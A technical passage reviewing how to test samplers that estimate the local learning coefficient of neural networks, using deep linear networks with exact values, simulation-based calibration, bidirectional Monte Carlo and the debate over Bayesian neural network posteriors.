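The formula depends on the widths and on the rank r of the target. First subtract r from every width, including the input and output, to get Δᵢ = dᵢ − r. Then keep the ℓ + 1 layers with the smallest Δᵢ. The right ℓ is the one for which the sum S of the kept values is at least ℓ times each kept value and less than ℓ times each dropped one. Finally, let M be S/ℓ rounded up, and let a = S − (M − 1)ℓ. The LLC is

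λ = [r(d₀ + d_N) − r²]/2 + S²/(4ℓ) − ¼ ΣΔᵢ² + a(ℓ − a)/(4ℓ),

where the sum runs over the kept layers, and the multiplicity is a(ℓ − a) + 1.

Of the layer widths, only the narrow ones affect the LLC. For example, a network with widths 2, 100 and 2 that learns the zero map has 400 weights, but its LLC is 2, the same as for a single 2 × 2 matrix, because the width of the hidden layer has no effect. For widths d, k and d, the formula reduces to the one for the query and key matrices of an attention head.

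If all the widths equal d, every layer is kept and the formula simplifies to

λ = r(2d − r)/2 + (N + 1)(d − r)²/(4N) + a(N − a)/(4N),

where a is now the remainder when d − r is divided by N. The first term is half the number of parabolic directions at the most degenerate optimal weights. The other two come from directions in which the loss is flatter than a parabola.

A network with ten layers of width 1,000 has ten million weights, so half its parameter count is 5,000,000. For a target of rank 250, the LLC is only 373,437.5, of which 218,750 comes from the parabolic directions. A sampler that captured only the curvature would give an estimate 41% too low, which makes this a reasonably sharp test.

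Adding layers lowers the LLC even though it adds weights, as Lau and colleagues saw when they evaluated the formula for random networks with up to 800 hidden layers. With equal widths, the LLC stops falling once N reaches d − r, and the last two terms then sum to (d − r)(d − r + 1)/4.

### Two layers that learn the zero map

The smallest example of different LLCs within one network has two 2 × 2 matrices and a target of zero. It has eight weights, so half the parameter count is 4. If the inputs are uncorrelated and have unit variance, the loss is the sum of the squared entries of W₂W₁.

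Suppose first that both matrices are zero. All the Δᵢ are 2, so S = 6, ℓ = 2, M = 3 and a = 2, and the formula gives

λ = 0 + 36/8 − 12/4 + 0 = 1.5,

with multiplicity 1. Now suppose that W₂ is zero and W₁ is invertible. Any change to the four entries of W₂ raises the loss like a parabola, while changes to W₁ alone do nothing. Four parabolic directions contribute 1/2 each, so the LLC is 2.

Pepin Lehalleur and Rimányi (2024), in *Geometry of fibers of the multiplication map of deep linear neural networks*, classify optimal weights by the ranks of the matrices and their products. For this example they list six types, or four if one ignores which matrix is which:

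| One matrix | The other | Parabolic directions | LLC |
|---|---|---|---|
| zero | zero | 0 | 1.5 |
| rank 1 | zero | 2 | 1.5 |
| rank 1 | rank 1 | 3 | 1.5 |
| invertible | zero | 4 | 2 |

The pattern follows from the geometry of the optimal weights, which form three sheets in the eight-dimensional space. On two of them one matrix is zero, which leaves four free dimensions. On the third, both matrices have rank at most 1 and W₂ maps every output of W₁ to zero, which leaves five. The codimension of a sheet is the number of dimensions it lacks, here 4, 4 and 3. The LLC at any point is half the smallest codimension among the sheets that pass through it. All three sheets meet where both matrices are zero, so the LLC there is 3/2. Where one matrix is invertible, the only sheet through the point has codimension 4, so the LLC is 2.

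With only two matrices, it is possible to calculate what a perfect sampler would return. At nβ = 72,400 and γ = 1, the average over the localized target centred at zero is about 1.49, so localization has little effect on the result at these settings.

### The first comparisons

Furman and Lau (2024), in *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale*, were the first to test the SGLD estimator on large deep linear networks. They drew the number of layers and the widths at random, filled the matrices with Gaussian numbers, and reduced each matrix to a random lower rank with probability one half. The product of these matrices defined the target, so the weights were optimal by construction. For networks of about a thousand to 100 million weights, the estimates were close to the values given by Aoyagi's formula. The estimates were also close when Furman and Lau started from trained weights,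 as people have to do in practice.

Lau and colleagues include the same comparison in the later version of their paper, with 93 to 100 networks at every size except the largest, which has 54. Computing resources limited the numbers, and some chains also diverged because all the networks of one size shared the same settings.

The formula gives the smallest LLC among all optimal weights, but the chains started at random optimal weights, where the formula is only a lower bound. Furman and Lau acknowledge this and say they expected the two values to be close but didn't know whether they were.

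The true LLC and the formula's value can be quite far apart. If one matrix in the ten-layer network of width 1,000 has rank 250 and the other nine are invertible, changing the low-rank matrix can alter the product in any direction. There are then a million parabolic directions, and the true LLC is 500,000. The formula gives 373,437.5, about a quarter less, so a correct estimate would look like an error when compared with it.

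Furman and Lau also ran two checks that don't depend on the formula. In one, using a small network with ReLU activations (which replace negative numbers with zero), SGLD agreed with MALA, a related method that uses the full gradient, for datasets of 100 to 100,000 examples. This suggests that minibatches introduced little error. But both methods used the same step size and started from the same weights, so they could share other errors.

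The second check used training runs in which a deep linear network learned a matrix one rank at a time. The loss fell in steps as the rank grew, and a modified LLC estimate rose at each step. One can compute the rank directly from the matrices, so it also serves as a known structure, though a coarse one.

### Special and generic weights

Hitchcock and Hoogland set out to fix the lower-bound problem. Their benchmark, published in 2025 and later revised, uses only weights whose own LLC they can calculate. These weights are of two kinds, and all the networks have equal widths.

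The special weights are the most degenerate ones, where Aoyagi's formula gives the LLC itself. Hitchcock and Hoogland pick a rank r between 0 and half the width and start with N identical matrices, each with r ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so every layer discards the same directions. In the zero-map example, this construction gives the point where both matrices are zero.

Matrices of zeros and ones look nothing like trained weights, so Hitchcock and Hoogland replace each Wᵢ by PᵢWᵢPᵢ₋₁⁻¹, where the Pᵢ are random invertible matrices. Neighbouring factors cancel in the product, so its rank stays the same, and the LLC doesn't change either. They build each Pᵢ from two random rotations (or reflections) and a stretch by a factor between 0.61 and 1.65 in each direction, which keeps the weights at a sensible size.

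For the generic weights, each layer gets its own number of ones, in shuffled positions. Hitchcock and Hoogland redraw the matrices until their product is nonzero, then disguise them in the same way. These weights can be of any type, but they are less degenerate on average.

One can compute the LLC of a generic point from the ranks of all the products of consecutive layers. Pepin Lehalleur and Rimányi show how these ranks determine which sheets of optimal weights pass through the point, and the LLC is half the smallest codimension among those sheets. This can be done by eye in the two-matrix example, but the number of sheets grows so fast in larger networks that the search becomes infeasible, and Hitchcock and Hoogland stop at about 10,000 weights.

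| Class | Layers | Width |
|---|---|---|
| Generic | 2–5 | 5–50 |
| 100K | 2–10 | 50–500 |
| 1M | 2–20 | 100–1,000 |
| 10M | 2–20 | 500–2,000 |
| 100M | 2–40 | 500–3,000 |

They generated 100 problems for each experiment and ran one chain of 50,000 steps on each problem. Apart from the step size, they used the same sampler settings as Lau and colleagues did for their larger networks, including batches of 500 examples. But they computed the baseline loss on the first minibatch instead of the full dataset, which is safe only if the data contain very little noise.

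### Five samplers

The benchmark compares plain SGLD with four variants. Two of them adapt the step size to each weight. RMSProp-preconditioned SGLD keeps a running average v of each weight's squared gradient and uses the step size

ε / (√v + a small constant)

for that weight, in both the downhill move and the noise. A weight with small gradients therefore takes larger steps. The "Adam-like" version, AdamSGLD, does the same and also averages the gradient itself over recent steps.

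The other two, SGHMC and SGNHT, give the chain momentum, so it keeps moving in the same direction for a while. SGHMC slows the chain with a fixed friction, while SGNHT adjusts the friction during sampling to keep the chain's speed near the intended value.

Hitchcock and Hoogland score each sampler in three ways at a range of step sizes. The relative error is (λ − estimate)/λ, which is positive when the estimate is too low. The divergence rate is the share of runs that end in invalid numbers. The order preservation rate is the share of network pairs whose LLCs are ranked correctly by the estimates.

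### Results at special weights

Every sampler reached a mean relative error of about zero at some step size. The two adaptive samplers did so over a wider range of step sizes, and their estimates varied less from network to network. Their advantage was clearest in the 10M class and smaller in the 100M class. In the 100K class, the results were mixed.

Plain SGLD had a mean error near zero only at step sizes where a significant fraction of its runs diverged. Two errors seem to be cancelling, since large steps inflate the estimates and short chains lower them. The benchmark can't rule this out, because it compares estimates only with the theoretical LLC.

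The adaptive samplers also preserved the order of the LLCs better in the larger classes, and did so at smaller step sizes than they needed for accurate values. This is encouraging for people who only compare LLCs with each other. However, the measure is rather lenient. Within the 10M class, the width varies by a factor of four and the LLC grows roughly with the square of the width, while the rank and the number of layers matter much less. By a rough calculation, ranking the networks by width alone would put about nine pairs in ten in the right order. Comparing different weights in the same architecture would be a harder test, and the generic construction makes it possible.

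Another practical advantage of RMSProp-preconditioned SGLD was that it failed visibly. Above a certain step size, its estimates jumped to orders of magnitude more than half the parameter count, which is an upper bound on the LLC, and its loss traces showed large spikes. AdamSGLD deteriorated gradually, with no obvious sign of trouble in its loss traces. An abrupt failure is much easier to deal with on a real model, where the true LLC is unknown.

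### Results at generic weights

Hitchcock and Hoogland compared the two kinds of weights by running all five samplers on both in the small networks. For each sampler, they used the step size that gave the best average accuracy. Choosing that step size requires the true learning coefficients, so these results show how well a sampler can do when it is tuned against them.

With every sampler, estimates varied more at special weights than at generic ones. Plain SGLD's estimates were accurate at generic weights but too low at special ones, and larger steps mostly produced more failed runs. The adaptive samplers' estimates were systematically too high at generic weights and at most slightly too high at special ones. SGHMC and SGNHT did best overall.

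The ranking depends on network size, with momentum samplers performing best in small networks and adaptive samplers performing best at special weights in large ones. The benchmark can't show which samplers are best at generic weights in large networks, because finding the true LLCs there would take too much computation.

Plain SGLD probably falls short at special weights because it runs for too few steps. In the zero-map example with ε = 10⁻⁷ and nβ = 72,400, a parabolic direction settles within a few hundred steps. A chain that starts with both matrices at zero wanders for around 20,000 steps before the loss begins to confine it. With five 2 × 2 layers instead of two, this takes roughly 600,000 steps, far more than the 50,000 in the benchmark. An adaptive sampler takes bigger steps where the gradients are small, so it crosses the flat region sooner.

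The success at generic weights is puzzling because even a perfect sampler can miss the true LLC there. In the zero-map example, the true LLC is 2 when W₂ is zero and W₁ is the identity matrix. At γ = 1, the localization lets every entry of W₁ move by about 1, which is enough to reach matrices that are not invertible. The larger sheet begins at those matrices and has so much more volume that it dominates the average, so a perfect sampler would return about 1.5 instead of 2.

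A real chain with ε = 10⁻⁷ moves each entry of W₁ by only about 0.07 in 50,000 steps, so it never gets near the larger sheet and returns an LLC of about 2. This estimate is correct because the chain has not converged to its target distribution, and a chain of many millions of steps would give the wrong one. A stronger localization would solve the problem in this example, since at γ = 100 even a perfect sampler would return about 2. But γ = 1 is the usual choice, and large networks have much smaller weights than this, so in practice chains may stay local largely because they are short.

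### Attention heads without a true value

Hitchcock and Hoogland then tried SGLD and its RMSProp version on a small language model, an attention-only transformer with four layers of eight heads each. They trained it for 75,000 steps on the Pile, a large collection of text, and estimated the LLC of individual heads at different stages of training, using sampler step sizes from 10⁻⁴ to 3 × 10⁻³.

There is no true LLC for an attention head in a trained model, so the samplers were judged by their stability. For the head shown, the RMSProp version of SGLD gave similar LLC curves over training at different step sizes, while the curves from plain SGLD changed with the step size. The RMSProp version's loss traces also had fewer spikes.

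Plain SGLD gives different answers at different step sizes, so it must be wrong for at least one of them. The agreement between the RMSProp curves is weaker evidence, because it rules out errors that depend on the step size but not an error that is the same at every step size.

### Deep linear networks are only mildly degenerate

The LLC of a deep linear network is always half the local codimension of the set of optimal weights, as in the zero-map example. For a general loss, half the codimension is only an upper bound. Pepin Lehalleur and Rimányi therefore call deep linear networks "mildly singular", and Hitchcock and Hoogland warn readers to allow for this when applying their results to other models.

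Deep linear networks don't provide a case like the loss w⁴, where a sampler cannot reach any minimum around which the loss is approximately quadratic. The minimum of w⁴ is a single point on a line, so the codimension is 1 and half of it is 1/2, but the LLC is 1/4. In a deep linear network, even a chain that starts where both matrices are zero and the loss is quartic soon drifts onto a sheet of optimal weights. At almost every point of a sheet, the loss rises quadratically in the directions that lead off it.

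Losses that stay flatter than a parabola are harder to sample. The networks with two parameters and squaring activations, where SGLD estimates were up to 75% too low, have exact LLCs as small as 3/124. If their losses grew quadratically away from the minima, the LLCs would be half the codimension, which is at least 1/2. Success on deep linear networks is therefore evidence that a sampler can handle crossing families of solutions and large numbers of weights, but not that it can handle this kind of flatness. Aoyagi (2025) extends the theory to some networks with ReLU activations, which might eventually provide harder test cases.

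### Adaptive samplers can have the wrong target

The adaptive samplers' good scores are surprising, because such methods can provably sample the wrong distribution. In *On the Convergence of Locally Adaptive and Scalable Diffusion-Based Sampling Methods*, Rensmeyer and Niggemann (2024) studied several samplers with adaptive step sizes, including the RMSProp version, and found that the error remains even with full gradients and vanishingly small steps.

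If a chain takes steps twice as large in some region, it leaves that region sooner and spends roughly half as much time there. Adaptive samplers take their largest steps where the gradient is small, so they spend too little time near a minimum of the loss, where the gradient vanishes. An extra term in the update would correct for this, but it requires second derivatives and roughly doubles the computation and memory. The inventors of these methods had argued that one could leave it out.

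For a single weight θ, Rensmeyer and Niggemann derive the distribution that the chain actually samples. If p(θ) is the target density and G(θ) is the factor that scales the step, the RMSProp version samples a density proportional to

p(θ) / G(θ)^α,

where α is the decay rate of the running average, usually just below 1. They checked this with a standard normal target, α = 0.9 and ten million steps. The samples matched the prediction, with a deep dip at zero, exactly where the target has its peak.

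A standard normal target corresponds to a parabolic loss, for which the LLC estimator should return 0.5. Under the density that Rensmeyer and Niggemann derive for the RMSProp version, it would return 0.95. They also analyse an Adam-type sampler that adapts the gradient step but not the noise. Its samples concentrate too much near the minimum, so the estimate would be about 0.24. Hitchcock and Hoogland's AdamSGLD scales both the gradient step and the noise, so it should behave more like the RMSProp version.

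Errors of this size didn't occur in the benchmark, where the RMSProp estimates were close to the true values at well-chosen step sizes. Minibatches may be part of the explanation. The bias arises only if the step size changes as the weight moves. *Adaptive Stepsizing for Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics in Bayesian Neural Networks* (2025) notes that the bias disappears if the scaling factor is nearly constant wherever the posterior has most of its mass. With minibatches, the running average of squared gradients includes sampling noise even when the weight is at its minimum, which could make the step size vary less.

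How much this helps depends on the data. If the loss is a correctly specified log-likelihood, the weight's own displacement contributes about B/(nβ) times as much to the squared gradient as minibatch noise does. With B = 500 and nβ = 72,400, that ratio is 0.7%, so the step size would hardly change and the bias would be negligible. But if the data have almost no noise, minibatch gradients near the minimum also have almost none, and the bias could be much larger.

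This bias could explain the overestimates at generic weights, since it raises the estimates, but steps that are too large could also do so. Hitchcock and Hoogland say they have no explanation for the overestimates. One could separate the two causes by letting the sampler adapt during the burn-in and then fixing the step size of each weight. Constant step sizes don't distort the target, even if they differ between weights. Furman and Lau did something similar when they rescaled two layers of a ReLU network in opposite directions, by factors spanning eight orders of magnitude. They set the step sizes by hand to compensate, and the LLC estimate stayed the same.

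Until someone runs such a test, the benchmark supports using the RMSProp version only to estimate LLCs in networks like these. The LLC estimate depends only on the average loss, which can be right even when the sampled distribution is distorted. Susceptibilities depend on how different quantities vary together across the samples, so a sampler that gives accurate LLC estimates could still give inaccurate susceptibilities. The same doubt applies to the attention heads, because a bias that remains as the step size goes to zero would produce the kind of agreement between step sizes that Hitchcock and Hoogland found.

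## Data simulated from a network whose weights are known

Deep linear networks have exact LLCs, but they lack the nonlinearities of real networks. The posterior of a nonlinear network usually can't be calculated, but it is possible to get one exact draw from it by first drawing the weights from the prior and then simulating the data from them. This method works for any network that assigns probabilities to its outputs, and statisticians have used it in several tests of samplers.

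### One exact draw from the posterior

Draw weights w* from the prior φ, take any set of training inputs, and let the network with weights w* generate a random label for each input. Call the resulting dataset D. The probability of getting a particular pair of weights and data this way is the left-hand side of

φ(w) p(D | w) = p(D) p(w | D).

The right-hand side is the probability of getting the same pair by first drawing the dataset and then drawing weights from the posterior given that dataset. The two sides are equal by Bayes' rule, so w* and D have the same joint distribution under either procedure. Given D, w* is therefore an exact draw from the posterior, and obtaining it takes only one pass of the network over the inputs.

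But a single draw is weak evidence, as *Validating Bayesian Inference Algorithms with Simulation-Based Calibration* (Talts, Betancourt and colleagues, 2018) shows. Suppose an unknown number μ has a normal prior with mean 0 and variance 1, and we measure it once, with noise of variance 1. If the true μ is 0 and the measurement is 2.1, the posterior has mean 1.05 and standard deviation 0.71, so the truth is 1.5 standard deviations from the mean. (The paper mistakenly gives the standard deviation as 0.5.) If a programmer wrongly enters both variances as 10, the mean stays at 1.05 but the standard deviation becomes 2.24, so the truth is only half a standard deviation away. The faulty code seems to recover the truth better than the correct code. A reliable test therefore has to repeat the simulation many times or extract more information from each draw.

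### Geweke's test

In 2004, Geweke proposed a test that needs only one long run. The run starts with weights drawn from the prior and data simulated from those weights. It then alternates between updating the weights with the sampler, given the current data, and simulating new data from the updated weights. If the update preserves the posterior, the weights visited over the whole run follow the prior, which is easy to sample directly. Geweke compared the mean of each parameter over the run with its mean in samples drawn directly from the prior.

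Coding mistakes and step-size errors both change the distribution that the update preserves, so a long enough run will detect them. But the run can need to be very long, because the parameters and data are strongly correlated, which, as Talts and colleagues point out, makes the alternation slow. If the example with μ had n measurements instead of one and a perfect sampler, each new μ would be close to the average of the data that the previous μ generated, and successive values would have a correlation of n/(n + 1). With 1,000 measurements, the sampler would need about 2,000 rounds to gain the equivalent of one independent draw.

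### Simulation-based calibration

Simulation-based calibration avoids this by drawing new true weights w* from the prior and simulating a new dataset from them in each repetition. Running the sampler on that dataset gives L draws of the weights. For a chosen quantity computed from the weights, the rank of the true value is the number of draws that give a smaller value than w* does, so it lies between 0 and L.

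If the sampler is correct and its draws are independent, w* and the L draws are L + 1 independent draws from the same posterior. The true value is then equally likely to take any place in the order, so over many simulated datasets its ranks are uniform on 0, 1, …, L, whatever the posterior looks like.

The example with one measurement of μ is simple enough to calculate the ranks exactly. The correct posterior has variance 1/2. Here are the expected counts for four samplers with L = 3 and 1,000 simulated datasets:

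| Sampler | Rank 0 | Rank 1 | Rank 2 | Rank 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 250 | 250 | 250 | 250 |
| Variance doubled | 206 | 294 | 294 | 206 |
| Variance halved | 299 | 201 | 201 | 299 |
| Prior draws, data ignored | 250 | 250 | 250 | 250 |

Each count varies by about 14 by chance. The second row shows the counts that the doubled-noise mistake from the first section would produce. The true value tends to fall in the middle of the draws when they spread too widely, and outside them when they spread too little, as in a chain that hasn't run long enough. If the draws are systematically too high, the true value tends to rank low among them.

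Successive states of an MCMC chain are correlated, which also produces too many very low and very high ranks, even if the chain is otherwise correct. Practitioners therefore keep only widely spaced states. For a neural network, the main obstacle is the amount of computation, since every simulated dataset needs its own sampling run.

### A sampler that ignores the data

The last row of the table shows a serious problem. A sampler that ignores the data and returns draws from the prior still gets uniform ranks, because w* also came from the prior. This happens in any model, for any quantity that depends only on the weights. Geweke's test also misses this sampler if it compares only the weights.

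*Simulation-Based Calibration Checking for Bayesian Computation* (Modrák, Moon and colleagues, 2022) showed that this limit comes from the choice of test quantity, although many papers had taken it to be inherent to the method. In the example, the true μ tends to have the same sign as the measurement y, so it ranks high among prior draws when y is positive and low when y is negative. These two errors cancel in the total, but a test quantity that involves the data can prevent this.

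The distance between μ and y is one such quantity. If the sampler is correct and we take one draw per dataset, the true μ should be closer than the draw to y in half of the datasets. If the sampler instead draws from the prior, the true μ is closer in 70% of them, and about 50 datasets are enough to detect the difference.

Modrák and colleagues prove that a data-dependent quantity, the ratio of the correct posterior density to the sampler's density, can detect any incorrect posterior. Nobody can compute that ratio in practice, so they recommend using the likelihood of the data instead. For a neural network, this amounts to using the training loss, which LLC estimation already records at every step.

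They also tried subtler errors in a model with two correlated parameters. When the sampler got each parameter right but left out the correlation between them, both parameters passed and the likelihood was the first quantity to fail. This matters for susceptibilities because they are covariances. Modrák and colleagues suggest using products of parameters to test for this kind of error directly, and one could do the same with products of losses.

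The joint likelihood can fail to expose a sampler that ignores a small part of the data. When the sampler ignored one data point out of 20, the joint likelihood showed only a small discrepancy after 1,000 simulations, although the likelihood of the missing point alone revealed the error fairly quickly. A sampler that skipped a few examples out of a million would pass any test based on the total loss that is practical to run.

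### Why the comparison should use the network's output

In a standard network, swapping two hidden neurons in the same layer, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, leaves the function unchanged. If the prior treats all the neurons in a layer alike, the posterior density doesn't change either. A layer with ten neurons therefore gives 10! = 3,628,800 equally good copies of every solution.

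In practice, a chain usually stays near one copy. Suppose it samples that copy perfectly. The weights w* that generated the data are most likely in a different copy, so a given weight in w* will often lie above or below all of the chain's values for it. Ranks computed from individual weights would then cluster at 0 and L, and the test would reject a sampler whose predictions are exactly right.

The remedy is to compare quantities that don't change when neurons are swapped, such as the training loss, the error on new inputs, or the output for one particular input. But these quantities also stay the same under any other change to the weights that leaves the output unchanged. They can't be used to check, for example, whether a chain has spread correctly along the direction in which a ReLU neuron's incoming weights grow and its outgoing weights shrink.

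### Bidirectional Monte Carlo

An exact draw can also start a second sampling run in the opposite direction. *Sandwiching the marginal likelihood using bidirectional Monte Carlo* (2015) introduced this idea as bidirectional Monte Carlo, a way to estimate p(D), the total probability that a model assigns to its data.

The forward run is called annealed importance sampling. It starts with a draw from the prior and raises the inverse temperature β from 0 to 1 in small steps, with an MCMC update at each step. Whenever β increases by Δβ, the algorithm multiplies a running weight by p(D | w)^Δβ. The final weight is an unbiased estimate of p(D), but its logarithm is too low on average. The probability that this logarithm exceeds log p(D) by more than b is below e^(−b). The reverse run starts at w* and lowers β from 1 to 0. It estimates 1/p(D) in the same way, so its estimate of log p(D) is too high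 on average.

Grosse, Ancha and Roy (2016), in *Measuring the reliability of MCMC inference with bidirectional Monte Carlo*, proved that the gap between the two estimates is, on average, at least as large as the Jeffreys divergence between the distribution of the forward run's final states and the true posterior. The Jeffreys divergence is the sum of the two Kullback–Leibler divergences, one in each direction, and is zero only if the distributions are the same. The average gap is therefore a numerical upper bound on the error of the whole distribution, whereas a rank test checks one quantity at a time.

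They compared the bound with the true divergence on grids of 49 points, where both can be computed. For a distribution with four regions separated by a deep barrier, the bound was 1.18 and the true divergence was 1.09. For an easy distribution, the bound was 0.07 and the true divergence was 0.005, so the bound was loose but still correctly showed that the sampler was doing well. They also used the method to find a bug in WebPPL, a programming language for statistical models.

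To apply the method to real data, Grosse and colleagues fit the model's hyperparameters, such as the noise variance, to the real dataset. They then simulate a similar dataset from those hyperparameters and check that the forward runs behave alike on both. They describe this last check as heuristic and would prefer a stronger one.

The proof requires updates that preserve each intermediate distribution exactly. MALA and Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) do this by rejecting some proposed moves to correct for the finite step size. SGLD doesn't, so the bound doesn't apply to it directly.

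### Chains that start at the teacher

Piccioli, Troiani and Zdeborová (2023), in *Gibbs Sampling the Posterior of Neural Networks*, start one chain at the exact draw, the weights of the network that generated the labels, which they call the teacher. They start another chain elsewhere and plot the same quantity for both. The second chain can't have reached the posterior until its curve merges with the first chain's.

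Ordinary chains can agree with each other while all of them are far from the posterior. A chain that starts at the teacher's weights begins with a draw from the posterior, so agreement with that chain is stronger evidence that the others have reached it too.

The test network has 50 inputs, ten hidden ReLU neurons and one output, with 521 parameters in total. The training set has 2,084 examples, four for each parameter, with random Gaussian inputs. The weights were sampled with a Gibbs sampler, which redraws one group of variables at a time from its exact distribution given all the others and has no step size to tune. To make this possible, a little noise was added before and after each activation function, and the noisy values were treated as extra variables.

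The plot showed the squared difference between the outputs of the sampled network and the teacher on new inputs. A chain that started with all variables at zero merged with the teacher's chain after about 100,000 steps. Other diagnostics indicated convergence sooner. The average gradient of the log-posterior, which should fluctuate around zero, did so after only 20 steps, and R-hat settled near 1 after about 60,000.

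Two chains that started at random weights stopped improving at an error of about 0.001, well above that of the teacher's chain. They would still have passed both standard checks, because their curves were flat and the R-hat between them fell close to 1 as soon as they reached this plateau.

*Gibbs Sampling the Posterior of Neural Networks* then compares four combinations of sampler and posterior: the Gibbs sampler, ordinary HMC, HMC with the extra noise variables, and MALA without them. Each was run on 72 simulated datasets, with five and a half hours for each run. With every sampler, fewer runs reached the level of the teacher's chain as the assumed noise got smaller. Gibbs succeeded most often over most of the range. In one setting, successful runs took 130 seconds on average with ordinary HMC, 2,700 with MALA, 3,200 with Gibbs and 12,500 with HMC with the extra variables, but ordinary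 HMC succeeded about 20% less often than Gibbs.

These 72 datasets have a small flaw. To treat all the samplers equally, Piccioli and colleagues generated the labels without noise, but the samplers assumed some. The teacher therefore fits the data perfectly, unlike a typical posterior draw, so the teacher is only approximately a draw from the posterior. They saw no noticeable effect on the test.

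Merging with the teacher's chain is necessary for convergence but not sufficient, and the paper presents the merging time as a lower bound on the convergence time. The teacher's chain could be stuck near its starting point and miss the rest of the posterior. Repeating the test on many datasets helps, because each teacher is a fresh draw and lands in each region with the right probability.

Piccioli and colleagues compared only samplers whose long-run distribution is exactly the posterior, which excluded SGLD. They could not apply the test to MNIST, because its labels don't come from a network with known weights. For MNIST they had to rely on checking that the error curves were flat, the check that had just failed on simulated data.

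### Localized and tempered targets

LLC estimates use a localized and tempered posterior, so the simulation has to match that posterior. Localization acts as a Gaussian prior centred at w₀ with variance 1/γ for each weight. One can therefore fix w₀, draw w* from this Gaussian, simulate labels from the network with weights w*, and run the chain with the pull toward w₀. The weights w* are an exact draw from the localized posterior. Localization also breaks the symmetry between neurons, because exchanging two of them moves the weights away from w₀. If the localization is tight enough, individual weights can again serve as test quantities.

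The centre of the prior has to be fixed before the data are simulated. It can be a network trained on real data, but not one retrained on the simulated labels, because the simulated data would then count twice, once in the loss and once in the centre. In the example with a single measurement y, the correct posterior mean is y/2. Moving the prior's centre to y/2 after seeing y changes the mean to 3y/4, and even a perfect sampler would then fail the test.

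The width also matters, because in a large network the usual γ = 1 would put w* so far from w₀ that the labels would come from an almost random network. The simulated problem would resemble the real one only with a much larger γ.

Tempering is easy to simulate if the loss is a squared error. With Gaussian noise of variance s², the likelihood of a label y given the network's output f is proportional to exp(−(y − f)²/(2s²)). Raising this to the power β gives exp(−(y − f)²/(2s²/β)), which is a Gaussian likelihood with variance s²/β. So it is enough to simulate the labels with noise of variance s²/β, which is about 14 times larger than s² at β = 0.072.

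This doesn't carry over to classifiers or language models. Their output probabilities no longer sum to 1 when raised to the power β, and the normalizing factor depends on the weights. A simple fix is to keep β = 1 and simulate fewer examples. About 72,400 examples at β = 1 constrain the weights roughly as strongly as a million at β = 0.072.

The loss with 2,000 directions from the first section, where the chain returned 518 instead of 939, shows how sensitive such a test can be. We treat that loss as a linear regression, draw w* around the centre with γ = 1, and simulate the labels. We start the chain at the weights that fit these labels best, which is allowed because the start may depend on the data, though not on w*. We then compare nβ times the loss above its minimum for w* and for the chain's samples. For w* it is about 1,000, give or take 32, rather than 939, because the simulated data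 move the minimum away from the centre. The chain's samples average about 517 and fluctuate by 22. The true weights have a higher loss than all of the samples, so a single simulated dataset is enough to reveal the failure.

A pass would show only that the chain reaches its target distribution, not that the estimate equals the true LLC.

### The dispute over full-network posteriors

Other researchers used these samplers for prediction before interpretability researchers took them up. A Bayesian neural network averages its predictions over samples from the posterior, usually the whole posterior rather than the part around one set of weights. Researchers have disagreed about how well this works, and their disagreement shows how hard it is to judge a sampler without exact draws.

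Wenzel, Roth and colleagues (2020), in *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?*, sampled the posteriors of two networks, one classifying small photographs (the CIFAR-10 dataset) and one judging whether film reviews were positive (the IMDB dataset). Predictions averaged over the samples were worse than those of a single ordinarily trained network, but they improved when the temperature was well below 1, which overcounts the data. Wenzel and colleagues called this the cold posterior effect. Either the posterior predicts badly or the samples don't represent it.

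Wenzel and colleagues concluded that the samples were accurate, partly because of a test with known structure. They drew the weights of a small network with five inputs, two layers, ten hidden units and three classes from the prior, and used the network to label 100 training points. If the sampler uses the same model and prior that generated the data, a temperature of 1 must give the best predictions on average. It did, and their stochastic-gradient sampler agreed closely with HMC.

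This is good evidence about a small problem, but the test couldn't detect errors due to minibatches because the sampler used the full dataset at every step. The experiments also included networks with one, two and three layers on these data, but the guarantee covers only the two-layer network that matches the generator. The result may not carry over to the photograph classifier, which is far larger.

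Simulating realistic data for this network would also have been difficult. When Wenzel and colleagues drew its weights from the prior, a typical draw assigned nearly all the photographs to the same few classes. Even in the small test, their first prior gave every point the same label, and they had to choose another. A sampler that works on such data may still fail on real labels.

They also checked the configurational temperature. This check relies on the fact that a weight times the slope of the negative log-density averages exactly 1 under any well-behaved distribution, which follows from the integration trick used earlier to find the LLC of w^(2k). It detects step-size errors without a known answer. But a chain confined to one deep basin satisfies the same equation almost exactly, so the check can't detect whether the chain has missed other basins.

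A year later, Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion about prediction in *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* (2021). They ran HMC with full gradients on 512 specialised processors. On CIFAR-10, this took as much computation as 60 million ordinary passes through the training data and yielded 720 samples from three chains. At a temperature of 1, the samples' averaged predictions beat ordinary training on both datasets. They attributed the cold posterior effect mostly to data augmentation (adding altered copies of the training images), which has no clean interpretation as a likelihood.

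That explanation is less convincing for the film reviews, because Wenzel and colleagues had already described that model's likelihood as clean. The two groups also used different samplers and different priors for it, with prior variances of 1 and 1/40, so the comparison can't separate these causes.

The main evidence that HMC had converged was agreement between chains. R-hat was below 1.1 for 91% of the predicted probabilities on CIFAR-10 and 98% on IMDB. It was very large for some individual weights, which shows that the chains were sampling different distributions in weight space. But the symmetry between neurons would produce large values even if every chain covered its own symmetric copy of the posterior perfectly, so these values don't show whether HMC had converged.

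Lucius Bushnaq argues in *This paper claims to sample the Bayesian posterior of NN training* that the chains did not cover the posterior. He suspects that they jumped quickly between basins and spent too much time in small ones, whose solutions generalise worse. His general point is right, since chains can agree about predictions without visiting regions of weight space in proportion to their volume. His proposed mechanism is less plausible, because HMC's accept-or-reject step balances the moves in each direction between any two basins. A chain that crossed between them often would eventually spend the right share of time in each. More probably, the chains rarely or never reached some of the large basins.

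Bushnaq started from the claim that HMC generalised worse than ordinary training, which he considers impossible for a correct posterior. In the paper, HMC did worse only on corrupted images and did better on ordinary test images. Bayesian averaging is guaranteed to be best only if the data come from the assumed model and prior, and photographs don't. The quality of a sampler's predictions therefore doesn't prove whether it worked or failed.

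In *Do Bayesian Neural Networks Need To Be Fully Stochastic?*, Sharma, Farquhar and colleagues (2022) reanalysed the published samples and found more direct evidence against full coverage. The three chains gave the same prediction for 90% of the ordinary test images, but for less than 60% under some kinds of corruption. To see how much of the disagreement came from the limited number of samples, they made artificial chains by resampling the first one, and these agreed on more than 94% of images in every case. So the real chains had explored different sets of functions. The ordinary test images showed little of this difference because the chains disagreed mostly about inputs unlike the training data.

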